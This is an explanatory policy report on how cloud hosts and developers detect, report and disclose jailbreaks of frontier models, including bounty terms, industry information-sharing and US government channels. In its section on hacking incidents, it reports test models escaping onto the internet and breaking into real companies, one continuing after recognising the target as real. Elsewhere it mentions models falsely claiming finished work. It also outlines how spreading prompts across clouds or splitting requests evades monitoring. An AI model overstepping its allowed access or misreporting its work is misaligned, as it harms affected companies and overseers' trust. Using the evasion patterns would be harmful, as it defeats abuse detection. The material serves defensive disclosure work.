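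AWS staff had taken over the review by September, but the exact date of the change is unclear. The old data-sharing setting was still in use on 5 July, according to Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock*. But the July version of an Anthropic help page already stated that Bedrock data stayed in AWS, so the practice may have changed before the setting did. By the time Fable 5.1 came out, AWS had a new setting for its own review, which Anthropic still requires as a condition of access.

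AWS has described the extent of this review in two ways. Its abuse-detection terms limit human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, but AWS writes in its data-retention guide that staff may review Fable data "on any request". The narrower rule would leave a serious gap, because a prompt that gets past the classifier that blocks requests may also get past the one that flags them, and then no person would read it.

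Even so, a complete record is useful after someone discovers a new jailbreak. If a red team found one that no filter had ever flagged, AWS could run an improved filter over the last 30 days of Fable traffic to see whether anyone had already used it. AWS couldn't do this for most OpenAI models on Bedrock, because it keeps only the traffic that a classifier flagged at the time. It keeps no Opus 4.8 traffic. According to AWS, in June this was true even when Opus 4.8 took over from Fable, so a reviewer could have seen the question Fable blocked but not the answer Opus 4.8 gave.

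The record of prompts is now moving from the host to the customer. According to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, Anthropic had come to see its retention rule as a business risk, and OpenAI announced a zero-retention option in August. In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers and the three big cloud companies. The customer can store the prompts in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans recent traffic for signs of serious misuse and sends any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate.

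An early version began reaching customers in November. Anthropic's head of safeguards for Mythos and Fable told Bloomberg that the company also gets an alert but can't see the data behind it, according to Engadget. Until the end of the year, some Bedrock customers are exempt from having their requests stored. Classifiers still check those requests as they arrive, but nobody can search them later for an attack that got through.

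A bank's own security staff can judge better than AWS whether an employee had a good reason to ask for an exploit. But they see only one company's traffic, and they may not recognise a new method in a prompt. Anthropic describes no role for AWS in reviewing these warnings, so AWS might learn of the method only if the bank or Anthropic told it.

### An attack spread over several clouds

Suppose an attacker has stolen passwords from three companies and wants to try 300 variations of one prompt on Fable. The attacker sends 100 through Bedrock, 100 through Microsoft Foundry and 100 through the version of Claude that Google manages on its cloud. Google's cloud also offers a version that Anthropic manages, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

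| Where the attacker sends 100 prompts | Who holds them | What Anthropic sees |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | No prompts |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | No prompts, unless the customer shares them |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | All 100 prompts |
| Any of these, for a customer that stores its own data under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | An alert without the prompts |

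Suppose monitoring software raises an alarm at 150 near-identical prompts, and an attacker sends 100 through each of AWS, Google and Anthropic. None of the three companies would see enough prompts to trigger the alarm. Under the June rules, Anthropic would also have received the Bedrock prompts, counted 200 and raised the alarm. The switch to review by AWS answered the customers' main objection, but it made this kind of attack harder to detect.

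Some attacks would be hard to recognise even with all the records in one place. An attacker could use one account to ask how a program checks passwords, another to find the mistake in a short piece of code, and a third to write a test. Each request is normal programming work, and together they look suspicious only to someone who realises that they concern the same target.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards could restore some of Anthropic's ability to spot patterns across companies. Anthropic plans to run the same detection for customers on all three clouds, so it might notice if several companies set off similar alerts on the same afternoon. It hasn't said whether the alerts will contain enough detail to connect them. The cloud companies could also describe a suspicious pattern to Anthropic in general terms, without sharing any customer's words.

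### Reports from customers and outside researchers

A host also hears about weaknesses from people who use the model. At launch, AWS asked customers to send feedback on Fable 5 through its public forum or their support contacts. Anthropic has its own channel for security researchers on HackerOne, a service for reporting flaws to companies, and Anthropic promised that a team would watch its main channels around the clock. A researcher who finds a new jailbreak may therefore report it straight to Anthropic, and AWS may hear about it late or not at all.

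Customers are good at noticing failures that monitoring misses. A filter for cyberattacks is not designed to flag a model that falsely claims to have finished a spreadsheet, but the person who needs the spreadsheet will complain. Users can also find flaws in the software around a model. For example, InfoQ reported in June that AWS recorded changes to Bedrock's new data-sharing setting in a separate log source, so a company whose security tools monitored only the usual Bedrock source would not have seen an employee turn on sharing.

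Outside reports vary widely in quality. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts alone, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic said in June that all the potential jailbreaks it had received were either harmless answers or minor findings that did not rely on any ability specific to Mythos. Hackers gain attention by making dramatic claims, and developers have an interest in calling the same results minor.

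A host can help settle such a dispute by running the prompt itself. It needs the exact wording, the full answer, the date, the model version and any special permissions on the account, so a screenshot of an alarming answer isn't enough. If the customer uses Fable without data retention, AWS has no stored copy to check, and the evidence may exist only in the customer's files.

Many complaints will be about harmless requests that Fable 5 blocked because of its wide safety margin. Support staff may have to sort through a large number of these complaints to find the few reports of something that should have been blocked.

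### What partners can't see

Even a host that runs the model may not be able to study its weights. AWS has a copy of Fable on its machines, but it built Bedrock to protect developers' weights, and its red team presumably tests the model through prompts, like anyone else. Microsoft doesn't run the Fable models. Anthropic, by contrast, can examine what happens inside the model as it answers, or retrain a copy to stop refusing and measure what it can do. A partner with access to Mythos can at least use it to estimate what an attacker would gain if Fable's classifiers failed.

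Partners also lack a full record of the model's training, which can make their tests misleading. If a tester uses a flaw from a public catalogue, the model may be remembering the answer from its training. AWS lists Fable 5's knowledge cutoff as January 2026, so a careful tester would choose flaws published after that date or plant new ones, as Amazon's researchers did with some of theirs. Without Anthropic's internal test results, a partner also can't tell whether a problem it finds is new or one that Anthropic already knew about and accepted.

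The design of the classifiers is only partly public. Anthropic has explained that they sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless, and that it doesn't intend to block every request. When a prompt gets through, the partner often can't tell whether the classifier made a mistake or Anthropic meant to allow the request, so it may report a permitted use as a broken safeguard.

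A finding also applies only to the version the partner tested. That may be a pre-launch copy without the final classifiers, and the product keeps changing after launch. Anthropic replaced a Fable 5 classifier within three weeks of the first release, then released Fable 5.1 about nine weeks after that and Fable 5.2 ten weeks later. A partner that spends two months on a study may finish it just as customers move to the next model. If it has kept its prompts and test code, it can rerun them on the new version to check whether the weakness remains.

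## How should a partner tell the developer and other affected companies?

A partner should tell the developer first, in private, and with enough detail for the developer to repeat the attack. Other companies may also need to know, because they run the same model or the same technique works on theirs. Several channels exist for such reports, but most suit outside researchers better than business partners, and some forbid the reporter from telling anyone else.

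### What a good report contains

Suppose a tester at AWS gets Fable 5.2 to write a working exploit that its classifiers should have blocked. The report should start with exactly what the tester used. In *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers said they need to know the model, the version, the user's location and the product or service used to reach the model. Most of the 12 reporting systems the paper compares collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to a free-text box. The AWS tester would write that the attack worked on Fable 5.2 through Bedrock, on a given date and in a given region, from an account with no special permissions. The tester would also show that Fable wrote the answer and that Opus 4.8 had not taken over.

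The report should then give the complete prompts in order, the model's answers, and a note of everything a person did by hand. Without that note, a reader may credit the model with the researchers' skill. In June, for example, Amazon's researchers turned Fable's output into test scripts themselves. For ordinary software flaws, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks for one vulnerability per report, the steps to reproduce it, a proof of concept and the possible impact. The policy gives an email address for jailbreaks and asks only for enough detail to replicate the problem, but a partner can follow the longer list anyway.

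The report should also give the number of attempts and successes. Twelve successes in 40 attempts would mean an attacker needs only a few tries. One success in 400 is still worth reporting, but the developer might deal with it differently, for example by looking for accounts that repeat a request hundreds of times.

The tester should also run the same tasks on an older Claude model and on models from other developers, and include a few tasks that those models fail. The comparison Anthropic published in June described no such tasks.

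Unlike an outside researcher, a host can report whether customers have already used the technique. AWS could search its stored Fable traffic and report how many accounts sent similar prompts and when. It should also state what the search missed, such as traffic from customers exempt from storage. Because AWS no longer shares customers' content with developers, the tester would have to write a new prompt that works the same way and send that to Anthropic.

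Lastly, the report should propose an embargo and list everyone who already knows. People who handle such reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether the finder has gone public or is about to, yet only two of the 12 systems include that question. Embargoes have no standard length. Project Zero's usual 90 days is long by the standards of AI companies. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to share the details after 30 days for the most serious ones and 45 for the rest, though a patch can change the date. It isn't publicly known whether Amazon proposed an embargo in June, or whether it warned Anthropic that Jassy might describe the finding to officials.

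### From receipt to publication

Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of ordinary software flaws within three business days, but makes no such promise for jailbreaks in the same policy. Some developers may not reply at all. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, emailed the developer SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak. He attached redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated response. He and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing organisation FAR.AI, describe the episode in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026).

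A large host is less likely to be ignored because it has named contacts at the developer, but having contacts doesn't settle disagreements. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release. In Gleave's experience, those developers listen, but then dispute how serious the finding is, set their own repair dates and don't guarantee that they will act.

Once the report arrives, the developer tries to repeat the attack. If the attack was found on Bedrock, Anthropic should test its own service and ask AWS to test Bedrock, because the two may be running different versions of a classifier. If the attack works only on Bedrock, the fault may lie in how AWS deployed the safeguards. While Anthropic prepares a fix, AWS can look for customers who are using the technique and suspend those it judges malicious.

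The fix usually involves training a classifier on examples of the attack, so a report with many varied prompts is more useful than one with a single prompt. The partner should still hold some prompts back to test the fix later, because a developer that trains on every known example might block them all and still miss the next variation. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, may withhold some of the text it used in an attack for this purpose.

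The partner then tests the repair with the prompts it kept. If 1% of attempts still succeeded, 300 independent attempts would all fail about one time in 20, so the partner needs about 300 attempts with no successes to confirm a claim like Anthropic's 99%. It should also send ordinary debugging requests to measure how many the repair now blocks by mistake.

Since no repair is likely to be complete, the two companies should agree at the start on what counts as repaired. They might require the attack's success rate on the withheld prompts to be below 1% on every platform that runs the model. Without such a test, the developer could extend the embargo indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest keeping the exact prompts and harmful answers confidential, but letting researchers describe their work in general terms after the repair or after a fixed period. Moussouris's review of Amazon's report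 was roughly this kind of description, and it let other experts debate the finding without giving them a script to copy.

### The channels that exist

Amazon went to Anthropic directly in June. Direct contact between two security teams is quick, and the teams can discuss details that no form covers. But outsiders may never learn of the report, so the developer faces little pressure to act on it.

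Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers researchers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that draws detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Accepted applicants get free access to a model with the same classifiers as Anthropic's latest product, but they must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may not reveal any jailbreak they find without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI's bounty programme on biological and similar weapons has a comparable agreement, which covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

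These agreements help keep attacks that work from reaching criminals, but they also keep them from companies that need to know. A researcher who finds a biology jailbreak that works on both Claude and ChatGPT may not be allowed to tell both developers. The researcher can't tell AWS, even though AWS runs Claude for its own customers. Anthropic keeps the right to share what researchers submit, so it could warn AWS itself, but the programme's published terms don't require it to. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company what is wrong with it.

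In July Anthropic opened a different kind of programme on HackerOne, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without an NDA, but Anthropic doesn't pay. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made this channel more open than its biology bounty because of the pressure it was under after the June shutdown, not because the risks differ. But the risks do partly justify the difference, since a software flaw's owners can repair it once it is published, whereas published instructions for a biological weapon mostly help attackers. That justifies keeping the model's answers secret, but it doesn't explain why a researcher in the biology bounty can't reveal that a jailbreak existed after Anthropic has repaired it.

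FLARE-AI is a free online form intended to let people report a flaw once and reach everyone affected. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released it on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The form has up to 30 questions, six of them required. The reporter downloads the finished report and chooses who should receive it. At launch, the system was still a demonstration and delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them.

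One route is through the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has helped companies coordinate software repairs since 1988. Its experts review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the developers, sellers and other companies that build on the model. They can also issue a CVE identifier, the standard public reference number for a security flaw, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. An identifier would be most useful for models with downloadable weights. Meta, for example, has no list of everyone who runs a copy of Llama, so a public notice may be the only way to reach them. A partner that wants the US cybersecurity agency CISA to act may have to file separately. CISA planned to require that all reports to it go through its own new platform after 17 November 2026,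 according to a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*.

| Channel | Who may use it | What the reporter may pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contact between security teams | Companies with a contact at the developer | Whatever their contract allows |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Researchers whom Anthropic accepts | No jailbreak, even a repaired one, without Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone | The finding to other affected developers, and to the public once Anthropic agrees the timing |
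| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Three kinds of safety information, to other members |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Whatever the reporter chooses, to recipients the reporter picks |

### Whether the Frontier Model Forum agreement covers hosts

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry body through which leading AI companies share safety information and draft common practices. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most serious risks, according to the FMF's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. They may exchange information about weaknesses in models (such as jailbreaks), threats to models (such as attempts to break in), and dangerous capabilities.

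The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI as the companies taking part. Hugging Face is not on the list. Google takes part through its AI laboratory, and it is unclear from the published documents whether the laboratory may pass what it learns to Google's cloud division, which hosts Claude.

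If AWS found a jailbreak that worked on Claude and on OpenAI's models, it could use the agreement to tell both companies, along with Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but sharing is voluntary. The agreement concentrates on dangers such as advanced cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it probably wouldn't cover a model that falsely reports having finished a programming job. Recipients may use the information only to make AI safer, for example by improving a safeguard or designing a test. The list of permitted uses doesn't mention deciding which models to sell, so it's unclear whether a host could drop a competitor's model because of something it learned this way.

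In February 2026 the FMF reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that it planned to try sharing with other leading AI companies outside the forum (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*). In May it said that it was still working on that expansion and that shared information had led to concrete safety improvements, but it gave no examples or numbers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Both accounts could be right, since outsiders would see little evidence of a confidential exchange. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much members use the agreement, which would help settle the question. It isn't public whether Amazon used the agreement for the Fable finding.

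### One fault and four announcements

A case from the summer of 2026 shows that companies can warn each other quickly in private, though the public may not hear of the problem until much later. Irregular, an Israeli company, tests whether AI models can break into computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models are supposed to attack only machines inside the test. But a set-up mistake left some tests connected to the internet, and models from four developers broke into real companies' systems.

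Anthropic found its own incidents by searching 141,006 of its test runs. It searched them because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. By 24 July Anthropic had identified break-ins at three organisations, and on Monday 27 July it told them and Irregular, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It published this account three days later. Anthropic wrote that Irregular had not known about the open connection before the review.

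Meta learned of its incident from Irregular, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Google also learned of its incident from Irregular, in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. If Irregular heard of the fault only on 27 July, it warned the other developers within about five days.

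The public had to wait longer. OpenAI described its incident at Irregular on 4 August, and Meta confirmed its own the same week. Google did not confirm until 18 September, seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Its confirmation followed a Wall Street Journal report. Irregular confirmed the same day that all four developers' break-ins were part of one issue, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

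Google felt that the hacks didn't require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google could point out that the three companies knew, and Irregular said in September that it had fixed all known problems weeks earlier, so the delay probably left nobody exposed to this particular fault. But the delay made the cause harder to see. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) argued that four laboratories losing control of four models would be about what the models can do, whereas one badly configured test is about managing a supplier.

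The supplier's mistake only partly explains what happened. Anthropic's older Opus 4.7 kept attacking after identifying its target as real, while a newer research model stopped at that point. A joint announcement would have had to describe both the open connection and how each model behaved once it was online.

Irregular tests models rather than hosting them, and the shared fault was in its tests, not in the models. But a host can also be the only company that sees one problem across several developers' products. It should then propose a single publication date to all of them and agree with them on a description of the cause. That may need the developers' permission. It isn't public whether Irregular's contracts allowed it to explain the connection earlier.

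### The proposal for a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give this work to an independent organisation modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports all year, check submitters' identities and judge every finding by the same published standard. It would then tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable repair. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay them a bounty from a developer-financed fund, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the repairs took. Until such a body exists, they want developers to narrow their NDAs, publish their grading rules and regularly share jailbreaks with each other.

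Barton-Cooper and Gleave look for jailbreaks themselves, so they know the problems at first hand but would also benefit from better pay and credit. For a host, the strongest argument for an independent grader is that it would make a warning easier to believe. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with some of the developers whose models they sell, so a developer may suspect that a host is exaggerating a competitor's weakness. A grader would also make the warning harder to ignore. Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry that developers avoid acknowledging reports because a record of known risks could help someone sue them later.

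The main danger is that the clearinghouse would hold working attacks on every leading model, which thieves and foreign intelligence services would want. Longpre and colleagues warn that any central collection of flaws carries this risk, and they designed FLARE-AI not to store reports centrally. A clearinghouse couldn't avoid storing attacks so easily, because its staff would need each one to grade it and check the repair. It could limit the risk by deleting the attack prompts after that check and keeping only the statistics.

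Google doubts that disclosure programmes are the right way to handle jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it says that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it prefers that users report bad answers through its products. Longpre and colleagues note that Google's bounty programme accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack the company defines, but Google directs problems with a model's content elsewhere. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two reporting tools in Google's products, the thumbs-down button gave no acknowledgement, and neither tool let them describe how a jailbreak worked.

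Google is right that nobody knows how to eliminate jailbreaks as a class, but a report about one technique can lead to a quick, partial repair. Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's technique in less than three weeks. Even if Google doesn't want to pay for such reports, it could offer a monitored address for them. For now, if AWS found that a jailbreak of Claude also worked on Gemini, it would do better to report it through a direct contact or the FMF agreement than through the button.

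### Whether researchers' rules suit a partner

Transluce has different rules for security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. It defines a security vulnerability as a problem that is reproducible, is widely agreed to be undesirable, gives malicious people meaningful help, and has a specific fix that the developer could feasibly make. These include universal jailbreaks and the most serious failures of cyber or biology safeguards. Transluce generally tells the developer about them first and publishes within 60 days. It may also warn other developers and the platforms that host the affected models.

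Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before it publishes findings about behavioural flaws such as flattery, manipulation and deception, because public knowledge of such a flaw may help people choose a safer product without helping attackers.

Amazon's finding is hard to categorize because the researchers could reproduce it and Anthropic could train a classifier against it, but Anthropic argued that it gave attackers nothing new, and officials disagreed. A partner should contact the developer before such a disagreement is resolved. A private warning does little harm if the problem turns out to be minor, and the companies can decide how to categorize the finding when they discuss publication.

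The distinction also applies differently to a company that sells the model. Transluce can publish a behavioural flaw without notice and lose little. If AWS did the same, it would surprise a supplier and alarm its own customers, who might have no replacement ready. Yet those customers may have the best claim to an early warning. A bank that knows a model sometimes falsely reports success can start checking the model's work without waiting for Anthropic to retrain it. AWS should therefore tell Anthropic about such a flaw at once and agree on a short deadline for telling customers, perhaps a few days rather than the 60 that suit a security hole.

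Other rules for researchers also suit partners poorly. Researchers put pressure on developers mainly by threatening to publish, but a partner may have signed a confidentiality agreement that forbids it. When Transluce is bound by such an agreement, it promises only to follow the spirit of its own policy as far as the agreement allows. A host can instead put pressure on the developer by no longer selling the model, but that would also hurt the host's customers.

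Anthropic's disclosure policy also excludes adversarial testing of models, as well as any system that another company operates. An AWS team that attacks Fable on Bedrock falls under both exclusions, so it can't safely rely on the policy's promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. It needs the same promise in its contract. Under the policy, Anthropic also asks researchers not to tell any third party about a flaw until Anthropic has given written notice. A host may have to warn customers sooner if attackers are already using the technique against them.

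Before anyone finds a weakness, the developer and its partner should agree on whom the partner may tell, how long it must wait, and what happens if they disagree about the repair. They also need contacts who can respond within hours, because in June Fable 5 was shut down just three days after its launch.

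## When should a partner also tell the government?

A partner should usually tell the developer first and allow a few days for the developer to check the finding. If attackers are already using the weakness, the partner should tell officials the same day. The partner should also choose carefully which officials to tell, because some agencies can test a model or warn possible victims, while others can take the model off the market. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 a day after Amazon's chief executive spoke to senior officials.

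### What officials can do that a developer can't

Suppose AWS finds a jailbreak that gets Fable 5.2 to write working exploits for the controllers that run water pumps. AWS can search its own traffic for customers who have used the technique, and Anthropic can do the same on its own service. Neither company can see whether a foreign intelligence service has been mapping pumping stations for months. The NSA might know, and such mapping would make the finding much more urgent.

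Officials can also protect people whom the developer can't reach. Anthropic can train a better classifier, but that won't protect a water utility from exploits that attackers have already saved. The utility may never have bought Claude, but the cybersecurity agency CISA can still tell it which controllers to patch or disconnect.

A third reason is that the developer may be wrong about how serious the problem is. It loses sales if it restricts the model, so it has a motive to call a finding minor, and it may sincerely believe the finding is minor. In June, Anthropic and officials disagreed about what Amazon's finding meant. If Anthropic alone had decided what to tell the officials, they might never have objected.

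### Why the developer needs some time first

As the developer, Anthropic can check a partner's finding in ways that nobody else can. It knows which requests it meant to allow, and it can repeat the attack and compare it with earlier reports. Officials who hear of the finding before Anthropic has checked it have only the partner's interpretation.

That interpretation can also change as people pass it on, as it did in some press reports about Amazon's finding. A phone call is easier to misunderstand than a full written report, and it isn't public how Amazon's chief executive described the work on the phone or how the officials he spoke to described it to others.

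Mistakes are also hard to undo. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks. By comparison, waiting three days before telling officials does little harm if nobody else knows the technique. Every additional recipient could also leak the attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

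These arguments justify a delay of days, not months. The developer needs time to reproduce the attack, but the partner doesn't have to wait for a fix before telling officials.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In 2018 the technology industry made the opposite mistake and told the US government too late about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in a method that processors use to save time. A processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early. If the guess is wrong, it throws the result away but leaves traces that can reveal data from elsewhere in the computer's memory. On a cloud machine shared by several customers, one customer's program might be able to read another's passwords.

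Google's Project Zero reported the flaws to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and ARM in June 2017 and gave them 90 days to fix them, according to MacRumors (2018). Google later extended the deadline, and the companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018. Intel warned some customers during the embargo. Digital Trends named Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba among those that knew, so the large cloud companies had months to prepare.

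News of the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws leaked about a week early. *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public* (Nellis, 2018) reports that US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, learned of them on 3 January along with the public, six months after Intel did. US-CERT first advised people to replace their processors, then to install patches instead, according to a news story copied on techyes.pages.dev. With earlier notice, it could have worked out the right advice in advance.

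House and Senate committees wrote to the companies to ask when they had told US-CERT and whether anyone had studied the danger to critical infrastructure. Intel answered that it hadn't told officials because it had no sign that attackers had exploited the flaws. It hadn't analysed the effect on critical infrastructure because it didn't think the flaws could affect industrial control systems. Intel also argued that telling more people would have raised the risk of a leak, Silicon Republic reported. A spokeswoman told the press that the companies had followed disclosure guidelines that US-CERT supported, according to ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public*. Intel had planned to brief the government before 9 January, but news of the flaws leaked first.

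Intel's first reason is weak. Intelligence agencies are more likely than a chipmaker to know whether a foreign government is using a flaw, so Intel couldn't rule that out without asking them. A former NSA employee told the Wall Street Journal that any intelligence organisation would have been very interested in these flaws. The worry about leaks is more reasonable, but an embargo that included Alibaba and left out US-CERT is hard to defend.

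The leaders of the two committees, John Thune and Greg Walden, later wrote to CERT/CC about the episode. In the letter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, they also argued that late notice to companies that need to test patches for a long time before installing them can significantly increase the risk.

The comparison with Fable 5 has limits. Many companies spent months repairing the processors' flaws, whereas Anthropic could retrain one classifier in weeks. US-CERT could publish advice and help companies coordinate, but it couldn't stop Intel from selling processors, so telling it early would have carried little risk of a sudden ban. Amazon's chief executive, by contrast, spoke to officials who could bring about a ban.

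### Which facts should decide the order

| What the partner knows | Whom to tell, and when |
|---|---|
| The attack has worked only in the partner's own tests, and the developer is responding | The developer first, then a technical agency within days if the finding holds up |
| Attackers are using the technique | Both on the same day |
| People who don't use the model need to patch or disconnect something | Both on the same day |
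| Anyone can download the model's weights | Both on the same day if the harm could be severe, because the developer can't repair every copy |
| The developer doesn't reply, or dismisses the finding without testing it | Officials, after a short deadline that the partner has announced to the developer |
| Officials ask the partner directly | Officials, with a clear account of what nobody has confirmed |

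By these tests, Amazon had no clear reason to go to senior officials on 11 June. Nobody has shown that attackers were using the technique, and Anthropic had the report and could test it. A few more days would have let both companies agree on what the evidence showed. But if the government had asked for Amazon's views, as it did according to one account, Amazon could hardly have kept quiet about a weakness it had just found in a model that officials considered dangerous. It could have sent the written report to a technical agency and invited Anthropic to add comments.

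A partner should sometimes go to the government even when the developer disagrees with its warning. If the partner has reproduced the attack and the developer still calls it harmless, officials should hear both arguments. The partner should tell the developer that it is going to the government, so the developer can send its own evidence at the same time.

### Where a report would go in the US government

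President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, a week before Fable 5's launch. Section 2(d) required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws, checks that they are real and helps distribute patches. Companies take part voluntarily.

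The White House announced the clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that the Treasury runs it with CISA and the Defense Department, and that it was already operating that day.

Section 2(d) doesn't mention jailbreaks, and a jailbreak has no patch to distribute. In the water-pump example, AWS could therefore send the jailbreak to Anthropic and the flaws in the controllers to GOLD EAGLE, so that the manufacturer can repair the flaws and utilities can install the patches. The manufacturer doesn't need to know which prompts produced the exploits, so AWS could warn the utilities without spreading the jailbreak.

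CAISI is a better place to send the jailbreak itself. By May 2026 it had agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic before release and had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Amazon was not one of the five. CAISI looks at risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Developers often give it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and experts from other agencies can join the tests, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. CAISI may therefore already know what an attacker would gain if a model's safeguards failed, which a partner with access only to the public product can't measure.

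But CAISI is small and unsettled. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In November two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report to it informally. The centre has stopped publishing its research and has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Some critics fear that politics could now affect its findings, while others hope that closer ties to the president will bring it more money.

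Anthropic has promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the letter that lifted the export controls says Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. A partner shouldn't assume these promises cover its finding. Anthropic considered Amazon's technique minor, so it might not have counted it as significant. When a partner reports a jailbreak, it should ask Anthropic whether and when it will notify the government.

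### The voluntary framework

Section 3 of the June order is about unreleased models. The director of the NSA uses a classified test of their cyber abilities to decide which ones are "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. Tech Policy Press reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

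The 30 days come before even the trusted partners get the model. If AWS were a trusted partner, the government could already have studied the model by the time AWS began its tests. Officials would then have some basis for judging a warning from AWS, and the developer could still fix the problem before launch.

The order gave agencies until 1 August to work out the details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and that a White House official said the framework was finished on time. On 4 August officials presented the framework to a larger group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

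The public still can't read the framework. Only participating companies get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). People briefed on the framework said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". The framework leaves out open models, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, so a partner that hosts a model with downloadable weights can't assume the government has examined it under the framework.

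Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and internal deliberations.

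The secrecy creates a practical problem for hosting partners. The list of trusted partners is not public, and neither are any rules for handling a weakness found after launch. The order describes only how developers deal with the government, so it gives a host no procedure for reporting a flaw in another company's model.

### Whether the government now licenses models

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new AI models. This is the administration's formal answer to accusations that it is licensing AI. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines, but the order rules that out.

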